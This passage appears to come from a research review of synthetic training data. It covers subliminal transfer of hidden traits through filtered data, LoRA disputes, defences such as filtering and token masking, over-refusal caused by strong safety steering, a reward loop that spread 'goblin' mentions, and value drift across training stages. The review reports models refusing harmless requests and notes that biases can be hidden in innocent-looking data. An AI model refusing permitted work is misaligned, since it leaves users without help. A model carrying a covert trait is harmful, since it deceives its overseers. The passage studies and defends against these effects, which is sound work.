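
### Why a shared starting point matters

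Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Suppose that the generator and the student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait changed the generator's weights by a small amount δ. Let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The generator's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jδ. If the student takes one small gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

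Δ = ηJᵀJδ

and the overlap between this change and the generator's is

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves either partly in the generator's direction or at right angles to it. This is true for any input, so the training data need not mention cats. If the generator acquired the trait through a gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step will also reduce that loss or leave it unchanged.

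A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, J′. The overlap then depends on (J′δ) · (Jδ), which can be negative. Most of the difference between the two models' outputs would also be unrelated to the trait.

The argument assumes a single training step, small changes in the weights, and a student that trains on the generator's full outputs. In practice the student takes many steps and trains only on the tokens that the generator sampled. The argument also does not cover how the filter pushes the student towards answers in the permitted format. Even when all the assumptions hold, the overlap may be zero or too small to affect behaviour.

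Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small handwritten-digit classifier from the original paper, which has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The generator learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns only to match the generator's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It classifies 55% of digits correctly without training on any, compared with 10% for guessing.

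Let g be the student's training gradient and t the gradient that would improve its digit classification. They pointed in partly the same direction on 78% of steps, although their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. In a second run, Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part whenever the overlap was positive:

g′ = g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t

Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore transfer a lot if it persists.

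*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derived the effect for the same kind of network. The signal passes through the layers that both sets of outputs share, and the number of extra outputs limits how much can get through. In its experiments, transfer required shared starting weights, but this requirement is less strict for language models.

### Which parts of the data carry the trait

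Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that traits pass through filtered data because of entangled tokens. A language model scores each candidate for the next token by comparing its final activations with a vector for that token. There are far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A generator that favors owls would therefore write those numbers slightly more often, and a model trained on them would become more likely to write "owl".

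Two findings count against this account. Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues report that a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favours cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had simply made the word "cat" more likely everywhere, the student would sometimes give that answer.

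Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a sequence where a generator that loves cats would choose a different number from one that loves owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these positions out of the loss mostly removed the transfer. This shows where the signal is, but it doesn't explain why a handful of numbers should change a preference.

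Blank and colleagues base their explanation on the finding that the cat prompt acts much like adding a steering vector to the generator's activations. The vector's direction affects the generator's preferences and, slightly, its choice of numbers. A student with the same weights can predict the numbers better by learning the same direction, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers removed this direction from the generator's activations but kept the cat prompt, the resulting data transferred almost none of the preference. Removing the learned direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of the preference.

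Their account may also explain why traits transfer weakly between models. Steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

The account also implies that a preference for an animal should not transfer if the animal's vector cannot steer the model. This was true of raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs in Qwen. But Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs into the same model by changing the training settings. Steering a generator on ordinary questions is therefore a quick check that can miss traits that transfer.

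In some models, the signal is much simpler than in any of these accounts. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often each number came first in a biased generator's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw at those frequencies. The new sequences had no meaningful order, but they preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In earlier work, similar changes largely eliminated transfer in chat models, so what carries the trait probably differs from model to model.

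### The dispute over LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of finetuning, and Cloud and colleagues used it for their open models. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains two small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r limits the number of independent directions in which training can change the matrix, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, whereas full finetuning trains about 16.8 million.

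In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank finetuning. They trained Qwen students at different ranks on numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats. The share of the students' answers that mentioned cats was 11% at rank 2, 39% at rank 8, 12% at rank 32 and 1% at rank 256. For other animals, the share also rose and then fell, but it peaked at higher ranks. Full finetuning transferred no preference. They suggested that a student can fit the numbers either by learning the digit patterns directly or by learning the preference entangled with them, and that it learns the preference only at certain ranks.

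They also found that transfer depends heavily on the system prompt. One student was trained on numbers written by a model that loved wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, turning on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect, and turning them off only at that word removed most of it. With an empty system prompt, the effect occurred at the markers that separate chat turns.

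Feng and colleagues dispute the finding about rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the rise disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. On 25,800 cat sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully finetuned student.

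Full finetuning did transfer the preference when the dataset was large enough. With 500,000 different sequences, students acquired a strong preference for cats at every rank tested and under full finetuning. Full finetuning needed a million sequences to transfer a preference for dogs. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times had much less effect at high ranks than adding new ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found transfer under full finetuning, in a model with 160 million parameters.

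Feng and colleagues think that the common factor is pressure towards simple solutions. A student with many trainable weights and little data can memorise the sequences one by one. A student with few weights or a lot of data can fit them more easily with a single shift towards the generator's preference. To test this, they penalised large weight changes in a rank-128 student that had shown no preference for cats after 10,000 examples. With the penalty, the student named the cat in about 80% of its answers. A developer who added such a penalty to keep the student close to the original model would, in this case, have made the hidden transfer far worse.

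Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures are close to a worst case. A developer would more often choose the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues chose it that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

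LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, although it makes the effect much easier to produce with small datasets. The finding about system prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt for training and testing. It is also unclear how the dispute applies to the original results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because Cloud and colleagues trained those models through OpenAI's finetuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method.

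### Students built on other base models

Tang, Anand and Paulo made the most systematic comparison of what the generator and the student need to share. They used Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. For each combination, they trained many students under different settings and counted those that favored the generator's animal more strongly than any control student did.

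| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results show that transfer does not require a shared starting point. This is consistent with the theoretical argument, which gives a sufficient condition for alignment between student and generator, not a necessary one. Transfer between different models was usually small, although the largest gain when both properties differed was 61 points. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other, because some models transmit preferences well but acquire them poorly.

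Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They trained Qwen and Llama students on a million sequences of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers and the Llama students did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer to a different model is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The evidence comes from Draganov and colleagues, who call the effect they found phantom transfer. They used a model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, to answer everyday instructions. A judge model, told what the preference was, then removed any answer with even a subtle sign of it. Student models from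 other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

Feng and colleagues later found signs of Catholicism that had survived the filter. They listed words that suggest the subject without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and about one answer in 200 contained such a word. A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the sampled answers with these words and 2% of the others. When the researchers generated the data again and filtered it with Gemini, low-rank students trained on the new data named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from one run, but it suggests that part of phantom transfer is ordinary transfer of meaning that the first judge missed.

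### What filters and other defences achieve

A filter based on meaning can remove what it detects, and a better one will remove more, but the remaining data may still carry the generator's traits. A stricter filter is likely to help more against faint hints in ordinary prose than against statistical patterns in numbers or code. Someone could also exploit this gap to hide a bias in data that looks harmless.

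Changing the base model is the best-supported defence against patterns specific to one model. When the data consisted of numbers, it reduced the share of answers showing the trait from most to a few percent. It protects much less against hints in prose, and it rules out the common practice of having a model write the data for its own successor.

A paraphrase is also generated text, so it can carry the traits of the model that writes it. Blank and colleagues found their steering-vector effect in paraphrased data as well as in numbers. Paraphrasing with an unrelated model that lacks the trait should work better because it replaces the original wording, but hints in the meaning may survive.

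**Masking tokens.** Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss works well in experiments where the researchers know the trait. To find these tokens, a developer has to compare the generator with versions that have different traits. This is feasible when the trait comes from a system prompt, but much harder when nobody knows the trait exists. Masking suits math or coding data, where the developer wants no change in values. In data meant to teach values, the tokens on which instructed and uninstructed generators differ may be the ones the student is supposed to learn from.

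**Limiting how far the student changes.** Liminal training penalises the student early in finetuning for departing from the original model, then gradually removes the penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues reported that it suppressed transfer in small language models. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that it mostly delayed transfer. Accuracy still reached 49%, compared with 55% without liminal training. Projecting out the trait's gradient worked far better, but it requires examples of the trait.

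Developers can also use a model's internals to inspect the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that gradients computed on data from a steered generator correlate with the steering vector. This may help with auditing, but like screening by projection, it works best for traits that developers have thought to look for.

These text filters don't help when the student writes the training text itself. Tang, Anand and Paulo had students write continuations of ordinary documents and learn from a biased generator's probabilities for each next token. The generator's preference transferred, and a few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. Excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge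 model's hidden trait can reach a student through the judge's scores alone. Developers who use on-policy distillation or a judge in RL therefore have to consider the values of the scoring model, even if it writes none of the training data.

The safest course is to start with a generator that lacks the unwanted trait, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4. Developers also need to test the student against a control trained on similar data from a generator without the trait. The tests should include the system prompt used in training and both direct and open-ended questions. They should also cover neighbouring traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the generator's. In Nief and colleagues' work, some students trained on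 data from a generator that preferred wolves named the wolverine.

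## Side effects of steering too strongly

Pushing training data hard towards a value can make the dataset repeat one behaviour so often that the student model shows it where it doesn't belong. This can happen even when every example is clear and sensible, and with any method, including instructions, rewriting and steering vectors.

### How reasonable examples teach an unreasonable habit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem when it tried to teach a model "appropriate agency". The team generated examples in which the model asked for clarification because a question left out something important. Each example was a good answer. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

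The team explains that all of these examples pair an unclear question with a request for clarification. The rule "always ask for clarification" therefore fits the data just as well as "if the question is unclear, ask for clarification", and the student can learn the first rule without checking whether a question is unclear.

Some simple proportions show what examples without X contribute. Suppose that in a share q of the examples the question is clear and the model answers it directly. A student that ignores whether questions are clear can do no better than ask for clarification with probability 1 − q. Its average loss on the decision whether to ask is then

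H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per example. A student that has learned the condition has no loss on this decision, so H(q) is the amount it gains by learning the condition.

| Clear questions per 1,000 examples | How often a student that ignores the condition asks | Gain from learning the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 10 | 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
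| 200 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 500 | 50% | 1 bit |

The dataset doesn't need equal numbers of clear and unclear questions, since 200 clear ones in 1,000 already provide almost three quarters of the maximum gain. But the clear questions have to resemble the unclear ones in other ways. If all the clear questions were sums and all the unclear ones were about travel, the student could learn to ask for clarification about every trip, even when the user had fully described it.

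The share of such examples in the whole dataset can therefore be misleading. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its 940,000 finetuning examples. About 250 of these, or 0.03%, correct a false premise in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. When a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the finetuned model wrongly denies that he did. These 250 examples had a large effect on questions with the same wording.

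Murray and colleagues then trained models on different numbers of questions with false and true premises. Removing questions with false premises or adding ones with true premises made the models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. The 250 examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to disagree with users, and leaving out the whole set made the model less inclined to contradict people in general.

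Developers can't rely on later training to remove such habits. In Tülu 3, DPO and RL strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the 70B and 405B versions had learned them too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two preference-based methods on data where misleading patterns were rare (10%) or common (90%). Models often did worse when the patterns were common, and no method was best on every task.

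### Excessive refusal

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured the benefit and the side effect of strong steering. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They used context distillation with an instruction to refuse, and a guard model checked the refusals before training.

After finetuning on about 40,000 of these refusals, the model refused 85% of manipulative requests, up from 9%. On three broader collections of harmful requests, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which merely sound dangerous, up from 2%. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this side effect.

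To reduce wrong refusals, the researchers generated pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. When they added about 5,000 of the harmless requests with normal answers to a refusal dataset, wrong refusals on 1,539 new test pairs fell from 33% to 4%. Refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 92% to 88%. The model therefore answered about 443 more harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. That may be a good trade for requests about political persuasion, but a developer would probably reject it for requests about weapons.

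The source of the normal answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own answers to the same prompts, after checking that the model had not refused. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15% to 5%, but unsafe answers became slightly more common.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation of why the harmless requests in training data need to resemble the harmful ones. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless elements, such as "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. A model trained to refuse the request learns to associate these elements with refusing too. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then took a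 Llama 3 model that had no safeguards and trained it on refusals together with either 22,000 generic instructions or 248 of these rewritten requests.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General user requests refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
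| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the matched examples worked far better with about 1% as much data, although the model complied with more harmful requests and still wrongly refused many harmless ones. The explanation doesn't fully cover the mathematics result, since school problems have little in common with requests about filing cabinets. The researchers also counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, which can misclassify an answer. A further test supports the explanation more directly, because refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 55% and then 60% when the researchers made the matched requests less similar to the harmful ones.

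### Finding patterns before training

Someone who reads examples one at a time is unlikely to notice that a third of them begin in the same way. After the clarification failure, the Google DeepMind team built a procedure that looks at many examples together:

1. **Scan.** The developer joins transcripts into batches and asks a language model to list recurring structures, rhetorical devices and behaviours in each batch. It can process several batches in parallel.
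2. **Cluster.** The lists contain many near-duplicates. The procedure merges these and keeps only patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. **Rate.** Each remaining pattern becomes a question for a judge model, which counts matches in a larger sample. A broad threshold includes loose matches, and a strict one includes only unmistakable cases.

The procedure works on both chats and documents. The team used it to investigate why a model had become worse at resisting a client's delusions. Too many training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this led the model to accept the user's account uncritically.

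The team tested this on two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data. One was the emotionally validating opening, and the other was a direct opening, in which the first sentence accepts or rejects the user's premise. For each pattern, the team removed the examples that contained it and trained a new model. Direct openings fell from 52% to 41% of answers when the direct examples were removed, and validating openings fell from 26% to 20% when the validating examples were removed. The delusion score stayed about the same in both cases, and both models still did much better than one trained without synthetic data.

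The team takes this as some evidence that validating openings do not cause the model to confirm delusions, but the evidence is fairly weak because the model still validated feelings in a fifth of its answers. The experiment shows more clearly that a filter can remove more than a fifth of the data and reduce a habit by only about a quarter. The judge may have missed some examples, or the model may have already had the habit. The experiment also shows that a stylistic habit can change without affecting a safety score, so developers who look only at such scores will miss the change.

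*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a judge model to predict which patterns in a dataset will affect the student, which counting the patterns does not show. The judge reads the dataset and lists the changes it predicts in a model finetuned on it, including changes on unrelated prompts. Each prediction must be based on a feature of the data and be specific enough to test.

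Murray and colleagues start from the trained model. Their first tool, SURF, takes a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It combines features of prompts, has a model write prompts with those features, and scores the answers. Features that often appear in high-scoring failures are more likely to be used in the next round. Using SURF, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying the sum was incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer.

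A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. When a prompt used formal language, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had requested. TURF retrieved the 1,000 descriptions of training answers closest to this behaviour, and 831 of them described answers to prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses come from one coding dataset. A developer needs access to the training data to trace a habit this way, and SURF finds only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to describe.

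### Preachy answers and repeated plots

A dataset about good character can have the same flaw as the clarification data. If every conversation calls for a trait, the student gets no examples of when to leave it out. It can become preachy, for instance by adding a remark about honesty when someone asks for a train time.

The Google DeepMind team told the generator to show a trait without exaggerating it or mentioning the source document, and asked the rewriting model to avoid performative answers. The team's best source document also covered when other considerations should take priority over a trait, much as Anthropic's constitution offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Such guidance makes the data harder to check, because a judge has to decide whether the trait was appropriate in the conversation as well as whether it appeared.

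Finetuning can also make models much more likely to agree too warmly with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, an open model, validated users who asked open-ended questions. The rate was 37% for the base model, 19% after midtraining, 81% after SFT and 76% after later preference training. The midtraining checkpoint may be a poor baseline, because in another test it could not give a verdict in the requested format. But the rate after SFT was also more than twice the base model's, so SFT is the first stage to examine for the cause.

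Stories and articles have their own repeated patterns. In many of the Google DeepMind team's early documents, a character criticised something Gemini had done, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The team believes that this plot gave the student a confused signal. The student could learn that people who object to an AI's decision are mistaken and will eventually agree with it, which would be bad for a model that should accept correction.

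*Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned models on very short stories in which a helper gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives harmful advice. The finetuned assistant began to do the same. When a user asked about a tripping kitchen breaker, it first gave safe advice, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker. The characters in the stories were human, so a plot can affect an assistant even when no AI appears in it.

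The Google DeepMind team responded by listing anti-patterns, which are things the generator must avoid. One is the conversion plot, and another is propaganda, meaning generic corporate praise of the model with nothing specific to support it. Other generators probably overuse different plots, so developers would need to scan their own data and write their own lists. A ban can also remove good material, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The team did not measure the benefit or the loss from these bans.

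### Fewer words and fewer viewpoints

Even when no single plot dominates, generated text tends to vary less than human text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested how one round of finetuning on such text affects a student model. They had models answer about 15,000 questions that humans had also answered. The generated answers were on average three times as long as the human answers and less varied in wording, with a diversity score of 80 out of 100 compared with 89. The two sets differed much less in meaning.

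They then finetuned Llama 3.1 models on human answers, on answers from one Llama model, or on answers from four models of different families. To see how predictable each finetuned model's answers were, they measured the original model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step.

| Training answers | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
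|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| From one model of the same size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| From four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| From people | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the student models slightly more predictable, while training on four models' answers reversed this effect. Students trained on several models' answers also predicted human text better than those trained on one model's answers. But mixed synthetic data recovered only a small part of the variety that human data provided.

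Using several models to generate training data makes values harder to control, because each model adds its own tendencies and biases. Finetuning on either human or synthetic data could also weaken the student models' safeguards. The students trained on synthetic data tended to write better answers, so their harmful answers may be more useful to an attacker.

Schaffelder and Gatt measured wording and general similarity of meaning, and a dataset can have varied wording but express only one opinion. A simple calculation shows how a generator can narrow the range of opinions. Suppose that a model has learned three views on a question with probabilities p₁ = 70%, p₂ = 20% and p₃ = 10%. Developers usually generate text at a temperature T below 1, which favours likely choices. If the model chose the whole view in one step, the new probabilities would be

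pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.7, the setting that Schaffelder and Gatt used, the shares become 81%, 14% and 5%. The least common view loses half its share before any filtering or judging. A generator that always gave its most likely answer would eliminate both minority views. Real models apply the temperature to each token, so the exact figures would differ. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) warns that when models keep only the dominant patterns in their data, they erase those of minoritized populations.

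Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, gives more direct evidence about viewpoints. He found that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adapting to different people's subjective judgements and at matching the distribution of answers in a population. On questions with many valid answers, the tuned models tended to give only a few. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews other work and concludes that post-training is the most consistently identified cause of lost variety, and that training on synthetic text makes the loss worse. However, instruction tuning changes much more than the source of the text, so Sorensen's results do not show how much of the narrowing comes from synthetic data.

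Sorensen's remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains models to infer the appropriate range of answers from context, using tasks from more than 40 datasets. He reports that it makes pretrained models better at following instructions and improves several kinds of pluralism. The drawback is that developers have to collect data that records how answers vary, and they can't replace that data by sampling one generator many times.

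Some narrowing of a model's answers is intentional. A developer who teaches honesty wants the model to stop giving dishonest answers, however common they were in the original data. Losing variety matters on questions where reasonable people disagree, and a general measure of diversity cannot separate this loss from the intended narrowing. Developers therefore need to check separately whether answers to disputed questions still cover the main positions.

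### Missing tools and invented ones

Models can also pick up habits from what a dataset leaves out. The Google DeepMind team's models sometimes became worse at using tools because the synthetic chats they were trained on contained no tool calls.

The team's main remedy was to mix the synthetic chats with the ordinary SFT data that had trained the starting model. Finetuning a finished model on synthetic chats alone was much more likely to cause strange behaviour. Mixing takes more compute because the developer has to repeat the ordinary finetuning instead of adding a short stage at the end. It also requires access to the original data, which people who adapt someone else's model often lack. The Charter experiments also showed that a small amount of conflicting material in the mix can undo the value training.

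Anthropic found an easier measure that may help with the same problem. Adding tool definitions to the training prompts improved its results on the misalignment tests, even when the assistant didn't use the tools. The student then trains on examples of good behaviour in a setting more like an agent's. The definitions make each prompt longer, but developers don't have to write new scenarios.

Tülu 3 has no access to Python, but it learned to write Python code in its answers to mathematics questions and make up the output. In one of its mathematics datasets, 65% of the answers use a Python library for algebra, and 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas that is very rare in the other mathematics data. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of the library rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The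 model still did this after RL that rewarded correct mathematical answers.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began with a reward in one setting and spread to others. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt called for playful language.

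The Nerdy style produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

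The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which RL rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model writes more such answers, and some of them enter the SFT data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

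OpenAI did not run a controlled experiment to separate the effect of the reused data from that of RL, but the history of GPT-5.5 fits its account. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. The filter needed care because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights, and users can remove the instruction with a short command.

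Goblins were easy to find because developers could search for the word. If the reward had slightly favoured flattery or one side of a political dispute, the same loop could have spread that preference, and developers could not have filtered it out with a list of words alone.

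## Whether values hold or drift over later training and repeated rounds

OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the company retired the personality whose reward had favoured them. Values might persist in the same way, or later training might weaken them. Values can drift within one training run, as a model goes through SFT, preference training and RL. Drift can also build up over repeated rounds, when each model writes the training data for the next.

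### Measuring drift within one training run

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through the stages after pretraining. They put together 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A model's value on a topic is these probabilities averaged over its answers, so the measure covers the model's positions but not its reasons.

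Let v_t(s) be the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t. Two numbers describe how it changes over a training stage that runs from t to t′:

drift magnitude = v_t′(s) − v_t(s)

drift time = (steps until v(s) is statistically indistinguishable from its highest or lowest point) / (all steps in the stage)

When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral answers on immigration became 38 percentage points more common (a drift magnitude of 0.38), and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training (a drift time of 0.09). These numbers are best read alongside the full curve, because a stance that rises early and then falls back can have a magnitude close to zero.

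When the same base model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model, its neutral answers on immigration rose by only 1 point, while supportive ones rose by 15. The mix of views in each dataset explains much of the contrast with WildChat. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat are neutral, while 67% in Alpaca are supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody chose either for its position on immigration.

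### Preference training and the value gap

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two popular preference datasets. They used DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, an RL algorithm that penalises the model for departing from its starting point. They conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them.

On one of their datasets, support on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 points under SimPO. Support on immigration rose by 18 points under SimPO, more than it had under SFT on Alpaca. "Rarely" therefore seems too strong for SimPO, though it fits DPO, where no stance on the three topics they list moved by more than 13 points.

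They explain the small changes by a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. The formula for DPO shows why this matters. Each pair changes the model's weights in the direction

βw [ ∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x) ]

where w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model still favours the rejected answer. If both answers support immigration, the parts of the two gradients that make support more likely roughly cancel.

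To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15 points and PPO left it unchanged, though PPO changed the model more when they weakened its penalty. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Preference training can change values a lot if the paired answers express different values, and a developer who wants to keep values fixed should compare the stances in each pair before training.

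Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only their usual SFT, then compared them with the finished models on several safety tests. The scores were very similar, which surprised the team. The team cautions that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

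Olmo 3 is one exception. Researchers tested its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each training stage with 43,960 questions, each of which implicitly sets one of 265 values against another. A judge model rated how strongly each answer favoured either value. The researchers then ranked the values with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value i a score sᵢ such that

P(value i wins against value j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

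The ranking changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during RL, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. SFT moved safety-related values up the ranking and DPO moved them down again, so they ranked low in the finished model.

Much of this movement may reflect a single change in how readily Olmo refuses, because the answers that most favour many of these values are refusals. Still, it shows that preference training can unintentionally undo part of what SFT taught. The two sets of results are compatible if the preferred answers in Olmo's preference data complied with requests more often than the rejected ones, which would be a value gap that its developers had not planned. In that case, whether values last depends more on what a training stage rewards than on what the stage is called. The effect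 of the constitution documents, for example, lasted through RL that rewarded the same conduct.

### A simple model of repeated rounds

Suppose a model shows some value in a share p of its answers. It writes n answers, and a new model trains on them and then shows the value exactly as often as they do. This is only an illustration, because real student models imitate less perfectly, but it separates the effect of chance from that of selection.

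Without selection, the expected share stays at p. The share in any particular sample differs from p by chance, with a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If p is 20%, this is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 7.3 points with 30. The next model starts from the new share, so the errors build up. After k rounds the standard deviation is

√( p(1 − p) [ 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ ] )

A filter has a much more regular effect, because it multiplies the odds of the value by the same factor in every round. A judge that triples the odds each round raises the value's frequency from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%.

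| Rounds | No filter, 1,000 examples | No filter, 30 examples | Filter that triples the odds | Filter that raises the odds by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% ± 1.3 | 20% ± 7.3 | 43% | 22% |
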